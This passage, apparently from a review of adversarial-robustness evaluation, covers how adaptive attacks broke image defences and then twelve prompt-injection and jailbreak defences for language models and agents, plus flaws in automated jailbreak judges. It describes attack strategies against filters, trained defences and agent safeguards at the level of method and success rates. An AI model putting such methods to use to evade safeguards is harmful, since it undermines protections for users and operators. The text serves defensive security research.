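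### Extra classes that absorb the attack

Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four versions of adversarial training and found that the networks mostly failed on the same pictures. Up to 40% of the altered pictures fooled the networks under all four versions. The team concluded that requiring a network to give an altered picture the same label as the original may be too strict.

They therefore doubled the number of classes by giving each of the ten real classes a dummy partner. Training pushes the network's predictions towards the real class for unaltered pictures and towards the dummy for altered ones. The defence then converts a prediction of "dummy frog" to "frog". Adding the dummy classes to standard adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Wang estimated that methods using no extra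 training pictures had been gaining about one point of robustness a year.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain where the gain came from. An ordinary attack succeeds when the true class y no longer has the highest score z:

z(y) − the highest z(i) with i ≠ y < 0

Against this defence, that isn't enough. If y′ is the dummy partner of y, the final answer is wrong only when some other class outscores both:

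max( z(y), z(y′) ) − the highest z(i) with i ≠ y and i ≠ y′ < 0

Suppose an attacker can choose between two small changes to a picture of a frog, and that all classes not shown have low scores:

| Picture | Frog | Dummy frog | Cat | Ordinary margin | Correct margin | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | frog |
| Change A | 8 | 11 | 7.5 | −3 | 3.5 | frog |
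| Change B | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | cat |

Minimising the ordinary margin leads an attack to change A, which leaves the answer at "frog" and even makes it slightly safer, rather than to change B, which fools the defence. Training has also made the dummy frog the easiest class to reach, so the attack will usually end there. AutoAttack then records a success and stops working on the picture, and the defence translates the answer back to "frog". In 2020, Tramèr's team had found the same kind of inconsistent loss function in an attack that designers wrote to test their own defence.

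Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that pushes down both safe answers at once. It is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for y with weight α and one for y′ with weight 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp( −c · (z(y) − z(y′)) ))

They also divide the scores by the gap between the top two, so that very large scores can't reduce the slope to zero. The constant c sets how sharply the attack switches between its targets, and a value of about 2 worked best against the network with the 58.61% score. With that value, α is 0.88 for the unaltered frog, so the attack works mainly on the frog score. After change A, α would be about 0.002, and the attack would work almost entirely on lowering the dummy score.

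The table compares their results, from the longer of two versions of the attack, with the scores Wang's team reported for the same training methods without dummy classes. MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method, limit 8/255 | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
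| MART, CIFAR-10 | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency, CIFAR-10 | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency, CIFAR-100 | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases the dummy classes made the network less robust, by 7 to 17 points. Wang and colleagues had presented them as a way out of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On the corrected figures, the first network simply made that trade, gaining 6 points of ordinary accuracy and losing 17 of robustness. The attack needed only three steps to do more damage than AutoAttack does in 4,900. (A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for this network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the corrected attack, which makes the gap slightly wider.)

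Yu and colleagues blame AutoAttack's objective, but this seems only partly right, because the objective is sound for a complete classifier. An evaluator could build one with ten outputs and exactly the same final answers by taking the higher score in each pair as the score for that class. The two margins above are identical for that classifier. The problem was that the attack targeted the network without the translation step.

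Wang and colleagues left this step out on purpose, arguing that white-box access covers the network and its gradients but not a step that happens afterwards, and that an attacker wouldn't know which dummy belongs to which class. But the 2019 guidelines say a secret should be easy to replace and hard to discover, and these pairs meet neither condition. They are hard to replace because training fixes them. Training also teaches the network to put 75% of its confidence in "frog" and 25% in "dummy frog" for an unaltered picture of a frog, so a few ordinary pictures should be enough to reveal the pairs.

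Wang's team considered that an attacker might try to avoid the dummy classes, so they tested their network with ten steps of PGD towards one randomly chosen wrong class per picture. Accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 65.10% under the ordinary ten-step attack, which they took as reassurance. But the targeted attack was also weak against the network without dummy classes, leaving accuracy at 73.02% where the ordinary attack left 51.81%. The dummy-class network did worse than the plain one under the targeted attack, which hinted at what Yu's team later found.

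### A checklist that noisy defences can pass

The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 would be of little help in detecting a dummy-class network, because its gradients are not at fault. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy falls from 74.70% at a perturbation limit of 2/255 to 6.74% at 32/255, much as it would for a robust defence. But researchers had also come to rely on those signs in cases where the gradients were at fault.

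The five signs were reasons to distrust an attack, but some designers used them to test the defence: if none appeared, they concluded that their defence didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers as examples of this trend and use one defence to show why the inference fails.

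The defence Parametric Noise Injection adds fresh random noise inside the network each time it classifies a picture. The network learns during adversarial training how strong the noise should be. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a standard network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked each version with ten steps of PGD from five starting points. They then repeated the attack on the noisy versions with EOT, averaging the slope over 25 random draws at each step.

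At a limit of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy. Five noisy versions kept between 55.12% and 63.40% under plain PGD, but only between 42.62% and 48.00% when the attack used averaging. The noise appeared to help under plain PGD but hurt under the averaged attack in all 16 comparisons, which also covered a limit of 2/255 and a network of a different design on all 1,000 classes.

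The figures also suggest how a defence can pass the checklist. Several of the signs compare one attack with another, such as a one-step attack with an iterative one, and noise in the slopes weakens both. The best of the noisy networks kept 72.42% accuracy against the one-step attack and 63.40% against PGD. The iterative attack was still the stronger, so the first sign didn't appear, even though the two figures were too high by 10 and 15 points.

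Averaging was already a known remedy, since it came from the same 2018 paper as the signs. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but they don't expect even the longer list to be complete.

### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

A popular family of defences that clean each picture at test time also uses random noise. Most use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds enough noise to the incoming picture to drown out an attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

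A white-box attacker needs the slope through the whole cleaning process, which can mean a hundred runs of a large network. Storing everything for the backward pass takes more memory than evaluators usually have, so early attacks relied on approximations. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, avoided this by storing only part of the calculation and recomputing the rest when they needed it, which gives the full slope. They compared the result with earlier attacks on DiffPure, which gets about 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right:

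| Attack on DiffPure, limit 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Designers' own evaluation, 2022 | 71.29% |
| First of two later attacks, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Second of two later attacks, 2023 | 51.13% |
| PGD with full slopes, 200 steps, 20 random draws per step | 45.83% |

Doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference, so the last attack had probably converged. AutoAttack's version for random defences was not a dependable substitute. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that DiffPure's designers had found cases where this version did worse than the standard one. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already found plain PGD more effective than AutoAttack against such defences.

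Later figures for DiffPure are much lower, partly because researchers changed how they count. Cleaning is random, so the classifier may get the same altered picture right on one try and wrong on the next. Older tests cleaned the final picture once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that a single try understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit. Their measure counts a picture as a failure if any of ten cleanings leads to a wrong answer. A picture that is misclassified one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing the old test, but only about a 35% chance of passing ten independent tries.

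Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, separated the effect of the any-of-ten counting rule from that of incorrect gradients. They found errors even in attacks that were supposed to use exact gradients. One probable cause was rounding in a widely used software library, which made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different points in the process from the forward pass. An earlier re-test with the DiffHammer attack had already lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 22.66%. When they re-implemented the attack with correct gradients and kept the any-of-ten rule, accuracy fell to 10.16%.

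Under the old rule of a single cleaning, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05%, close to Li's figure. DiffPure may therefore stop nearly half of attacks when the attacker gets only one try. That is little help to a spam filter, because senders can try again as often as they like. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the right way to handle randomness as still under debate, and cites an estimate of 16.8% with the randomness controlled.

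Kassis and colleagues also took a majority vote over ten cleanings, which left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy under their standard attack. An attack that made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels reduced accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 cleanings. This attack used a limit based on human perception instead of the usual limit per pixel, so the result shows a weakness but does not disprove the original claim.

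Another defence, MimicDiffusion, has low accuracy under either way of counting. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy. The guidance is itself a slope, so an attacker has to take the slope of a slope, which standard software doesn't do unless told to. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original attack therefore had no meaningful direction to follow. With the missing part of the calculation restored, accuracy was 2.73% when a picture counted as a failure if any of its 128 cleaned versions was misclassified, and 25.78% by majority vote.

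*CLIPure* (2025) reported a similarly high score of 91.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, against a previous best of 71.7%. Its defence cleans the internal representation of an image in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. How far such a score can be trusted depends on the slopes that the attack received. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found that scores for defences that clean a picture by solving an optimisation problem can be severely inflated when the attack doesn't compute slopes through the whole optimisation.

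Scores of 91% and 93% are suspiciously high. Bartoldson and colleagues had estimated that people would correctly classify only about 90% of pictures altered to attack the best RobustBench network, so these defences would have to do better than people on similar pictures. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised defences such as DiffPure, but designers can still run AutoAttack on such a defence themselves and publish the result.

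The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, whose re-test had a bug of its own, looked more plausible. It scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and when its designers ran an attack without limits towards "cat", the picture took on cat-like features, as happens with networks that really are robust. But the designers' attack code passed Zimmermann's test with planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then lowered the score in stages:

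| Attack on the same defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adversarial examples made on a version with a simpler final step | 32.6% |
| Slopes averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws, another loss function | 11.3% |

The largest drop came from the one change that required studying the defence. The defence's final step combines the predictions from several layers in an unusual way that makes the gradients less useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with a plain average while they searched for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the original defence.

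### Gaming or selection

Yu and colleagues write that dummy-class defences deliberately exploit the weaknesses of standard tests. Wang's paper gives little support for the claim that this was deliberate, because Wang and colleagues disclose much that people hiding a trick would probably leave out. They state openly that the attacker isn't given the translation step, raise the possibility of bypassing the dummies, run a poor test of it, and release their code.

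The paper does show how a test's blind spot can shape a defence's design without anyone intending it. To show why their labels mix the two classes in a pair, Wang and colleagues also trained a simplified network whose labels put untouched pictures entirely in the real class and altered ones entirely in the dummy class. Its accuracy was surprisingly high under ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. They used this result to guide their actual method, which scores well under both. Introducing the dummy classes too early in training also left the AutoAttack score up to 20 points below the PGD score, and the published version introduces them later.

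Careful designers should use a stronger test to choose between variants, but when AutoAttack is the final check, this process keeps both designs that are robust and designs that AutoAttack attacks badly, since both can score highly. If real gains come at about a point a year, a sudden gain of 12 points is more likely to come from a design that AutoAttack attacks badly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that researchers have compared misleading slopes to reward hacking, in which a system trained to earn a high score finds a way to do so without performing the intended task. It warns that a defence may end up relying on such slopes despite its designers' best efforts. Publication adds another round of selection, because papers with record scores are easier to publish.

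Evaluators can revise a fixed test once they know how it fails, and they have begun to do so for cleaning defences. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new cleaning defence, cites the evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences. It instead uses PGD with exact slopes, 200 steps and 20 draws, the same settings as Li and colleagues, and keeps AutoAttack, with full slopes, for comparisons with adversarial training. However, this revision came four years after DiffPure, and the new settings are now a fixed test too. Yu's attack is narrower still, as it assumes that every class has exactly one dummy.

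A designer therefore also needs an adaptive attack that targets the whole defence, from the incoming picture to the final answer, and counts only a wrong final answer as a success. It should start where the design departs from an ordinary classifier, because nobody built the standard test with that part in mind. This takes work but seldom requires new techniques. Zhang and colleagues broke the ensemble defence using only existing ones, and they think breaking a new defence now mainly means applying known methods rigorously until one works or all have failed.

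## Twelve defences for language models

By 2020, nearly everyone who published an image defence had at least tried an adaptive attack on it. Research on defences for language models mostly started over without this practice.

An attacker can usually give a language model any text, so researchers define the threat mainly by what the attacker wants. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to send messages, make payments or delete files. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. A weak attack makes this rate too low, so the defence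 looks stronger than it is.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve such defences. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on the re-tests of image defences. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### Four types of defence and four families of attacker

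The twelve defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the model's input to keep it on its proper task or stop it from producing harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that look for attacks in the text going into or out of the model.
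- Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence under its designers' own evaluation setup and added a few other benchmarks. For most of the defences against prompt injection they used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does a user's task while an attacker tries to make it do something else. They used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. For each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They say that none of the ideas behind these attacks was new. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated judges make mistakes.

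The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo.

### From near zero to above 90%

In their original evaluations, most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero. In the re-test, the rate was about 90% or higher for ten of them. Attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. The two exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, where the attack made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

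Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ and so does what counts as success. They wanted to show that the original evaluations were misleading, and did not set out to rank the defences. Seven of the twelve do share a benchmark and a set of underlying models, which allows a closer look:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
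|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Small differences between rows mean little even here, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot from run to run. The Protect AI row also leaves out some of the attacker's goals.

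In the study, the success rate of attacks on the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rises strikingly from about 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. But the 1% comes from a single combination, Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a weak test showed that the defence had very little effect. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so a designer who tested only on that model could have published a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

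GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search attack better. On that model, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences are no improvement on an undefended model. The drop may reflect real protection or chance in a single run. The researchers expect that a bigger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't test this.

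Together, the contest entrants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios attacked by both people and the search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it counts a success by any of them but gives the search only one run. Of the three entrants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

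The contest also shows that how strong a defence looks depends on how evaluators count successful attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it, but entrants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models in the contest. Diffusion-based image defences had raised the same issue.

### Why the original tests were weaker than those for images

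Against image classifiers, PGD takes little compute and no person could match it by hand. Text is harder to search because words can't change by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the answer. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. The best known, GCG, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error, so language-model researchers have no equivalent of AutoAttack.

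Many designers instead reused fixed sets of attack prompts from earlier papers. These prompts had worked against some model when they were published, but designers can build a defence around such a set, and a defence's success against it is weak evidence that it will stop attacks written later. Others ran a generic automated attack on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. There was no common procedure either, so each paper could choose its own benchmark and measure of success. Nasr and colleagues judge adaptive evaluation to be "strictly worse" than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

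They also think the three defences that train on attacks repeat an old mistake. Training on a fixed or weak set of attacks had already failed for image classifiers, and it failed again for language models. For image classifiers, only training with attacks that were renewed throughout had worked.

Even a designer who tries an adaptive attack may not get a meaningful result. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a trained defence for agents, reports trying a published attack that learns from a reward. The reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attack had nothing to learn from, much like PGD on a network with zero slope. *RAISED* notes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

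### Whether the attacker is realistic

The twelve-defence study assumes an attacker who has plenty of computing power, can make many attempts and often knows how the defence works. Someone who plants a malicious instruction in an email may have none of these advantages, so a success rate of 95% could greatly overstate the danger.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the weakness of the tester. A defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if current technology can't supply that much. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet this standard.

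This is a good answer to a designer who claims robustness. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to install a filter, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can be worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But the attacks did not require unlimited effort. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The attacker's access is easier to question, because in the tests of filters the search had access to the filter's confidence that it had found an attack, which a real attacker might not have.

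In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agent defences with a much weaker attacker. They consider the twelve-defence study a valuable worst-case test, but object that people often helped to create its attacks, which makes the study hard to reproduce or run at scale. Their automated attacker is given no information about which defence is in use, receives only a success or failure result for an attack, and has six rounds to improve that attack.

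With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. The objection is therefore partly right, since a modest attacker does much less damage than the one in the twelve-defence study. But the fixed test still understated what a modest attacker could do, because PIGuard had looked perfect in it.

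Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill or knowledge by trying repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

### Agent defences that failed in 2026

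Several groups tested agent defences against adaptive attacks in 2026, and many of the defences failed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites. The attacker had only ten rounds against each defence, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final action, such as submitting login details. The average attack success rate was 91.87% across ten defence setups for agents that work from screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven setups for agents that can also read a page's code.

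*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that didn't break used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

Developers have made the models themselves much harder to attack, but how much harder depends on who is testing. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, at Google DeepMind, used groups of AI agents to attack other models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted the first 150 attempts, so higher is better:

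| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A tester using only the two weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. When the strongest attacker had its full budget of up to 320 attempts, Argon resisted in only 66% of scenarios. Google's researchers switched off the protections that normally surround its models, so these results don't estimate the risk to customers. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, to measure whether a model keeps following its user's instructions separately from whether it detects danger.

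Even attacks written by people become a fixed test once someone records and reuses them. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), entrants attacked 13 models and saw the results as they worked. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

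Some designers now train their defences against attackers that change, and report very low success rates for adaptive attacks. *CoER* (2026) trains the defence and its attackers together, and reports that the attack success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, report average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models, and none of six adaptive attacks reached 10%. *AttriGuard* (2026) includes a test against an adaptive attacker that is given a description of the defence. This is better practice than reusing old prompts, but the designers are still testing their own work, as the designers of the thirteen image defences did before 2020.

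### Agent defences that held, and what they cost

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences such as CaMeL, which has the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios the attack couldn't have succeeded against such a defence, because the injected text could not have changed the plan. Their results therefore don't show how well this approach resists attack.

CaMeL belongs to a group of defences that limit what the agent can do even if an attacker fools the model. Progent checks every tool call against a set of permissions. ROPE lets the agent use a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value can be traced to the user. Rewording an injection doesn't change the permissions or where a value came from, so an attacker has fewer ways to get past these defences than to get past a filter.

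These defences did best in the *AutoDojo* tests. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall. *ROPE* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks had a negligible effect on its defence, and that defences which judge an agent's behaviour as it runs did worse. Neither paper is an independent source on ROPE, because Ma and three other *AutoDojo* researchers also designed it.

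Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack they wrote specially for it. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time against Progent. The special attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent is robust, because a special attack that does worse than the standard one is probably poor. They acknowledge this possibility, and they also acknowledge that they used one small model and one handmade attack. They work for a company that is building security products of this kind.

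In one case, an adaptive test led the designers to improve their defence. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) limits both an agent's individual actions and how much it may do in total during a task. On one part of a benchmark called DTap, fixed attacks succeeded against RATION 6.4% of the time, and two automated adaptive attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. The successful attacks mostly tampered with the agent's tool descriptions, which Du's team had assumed in their threat model to be trustworthy. When the team added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions, the success rates of both adaptive attacks fell to 1.2%.

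Du and colleagues also tested rival defences on other benchmarks, with less encouraging results. On DTap as a whole, prepared attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time without a defence, 31.1% with Progent and 28.4% with CaMeL. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time with Progent and 0.2% with CaMeL. But even when it wasn't attacked, the agent completed only 6.7% of its AgentDyn tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL, compared with 68.3% without a defence. An agent can have an attack success rate of zero by doing nothing, whereas a classifier can't earn a high robust accuracy by refusing to answer, because only correct answers count.

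## Automated judges and inflated attack success rates

Most of the wrong scores so far made a defence look better than it was. Researchers who propose attacks have the opposite incentive, because a high attack success rate makes their method look important. An evaluator that counts harmless outputs as successes overstates the attack's strength and understates the model's robustness.

Judging errors could hardly inflate attack success rates for image classifiers. People label every test picture beforehand and the classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so a program only has to compare two names. A language model that receives a harmful request can refuse, comply, ramble or produce nonsense that happens to contain the right words, and there is no correct label to compare the output with. Someone has to read the output and decide whether it is harmful. An attack can produce thousands of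 outputs, so researchers usually leave this to a judge, a language model that reads the request and the output and gives a verdict or a score.

An older method searches the output for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages, using 50 requests on each of three models. The phrase search counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, while a language model with written scoring criteria counted 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 final outputs were just the request translated back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

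### An audit with 6,642 human labels

A language-model judge is clearly better than a phrase search, but it can make mistakes too. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often. (Schwinn had also co-written the 2025 position paper on misplaced objectives.) They took 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack methods, known as direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. A first judge, StrongREJECT, picked out the outputs it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale:

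1. explicit refusal
2. indirect refusal
3. partial compliance
4. compliance with reservations
5. full compliance

Outputs rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, including attempts to comply whose instructions would not have worked. This rule makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. The team labelled 2,370 outputs and hired people to label the rest. It reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95%.

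They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the judge that comes with HarmBench. For this they used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better. (The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.)

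Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to three differences between the outputs developers use to validate a judge and those it scores in attack research. They call the first attack shift, since an attack can produce garbled text unlike anything the judge was trained on. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, where guessing would give 50%. Changing JailJudge's threshold for calling an output harmful would not help much, because its scores barely separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

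Model shift arises because models phrase things differently. With direct prompting, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. Across all the judges, outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to assess.

Such differences can make two equally robust models look unequal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate an evaluator should expect to report:

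reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. In a test with 100 outputs per model, the numbers would be:

| | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Reported success rate |
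|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Model B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but a reader would conclude that B is much easier to attack.

Data shift concerns the requests. Schwinn's team expected subtle propaganda, for example, to be harder to recognise than explicit violence, and found that the judges' accuracy varied by topic and by request. The judges averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 requests they handled best. If every request counts equally, their accuracy on the other 59 must have averaged between 41% and 48%, depending on which overall figure is right, which is worse than guessing.

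### Correcting for precision

A judge's precision is the share of the outputs it flags that really are harmful. Multiplying a reported success rate by the precision removes the false successes. If a paper reports 80% and only 40% of the flagged outputs are harmful, then

corrected rate = 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%

In one of the audit's comparisons, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N generates many outputs and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, so it tends to select outputs that the judge has wrongly rated as harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide its search, which can have a similar effect. The people who designed these attacks weren't trying to fool the judge, just as Wang's team hadn't set out to exploit AutoAttack with dummy classes.

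The correction works well for a judge that flags too many outputs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench judge on the 596 outputs that its developers had used to validate it. People labelled about 270 of them (45%) harmful. Gao's percentages imply that the judge flagged about 315 (53%), including 263 of the harmful ones. Multiplying 53% by the judge's precision of 83.5% gives 44%, very close to the 45% that people labelled harmful.

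This correction doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed. A small general-purpose model that Gao used as a judge flagged only about 50 of the same 596 outputs, 47 of them correctly. The resulting attack success rate of 8.4% was already far too low, and the correction would lower it to 7.9%. A full correction also divides by the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. In the example above, if the judge caught four fifths of them, the true rate would be 32% / 0.8 = 40%.

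### How repeated sampling creates successes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different output each time. Evaluators often sample many outputs and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose that all the outputs are harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. With 100 independent samples, the chance of at least one false success is

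1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the audit. If the judge mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless outputs as harmful, an attack that never produced a harmful output would have a reported success rate of 63% after 10,000 attempts.

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudged every output for one request in a hundred and none for the rest, repeated sampling would leave the false success rate at 1%. The effect in practice should lie between this case and full independence, which is why Nguyen and colleagues say evaluators should validate the whole procedure, including the sampling, and not only the judge's verdicts on single outputs.

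They also ran an experiment with no attack. They sent Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness.

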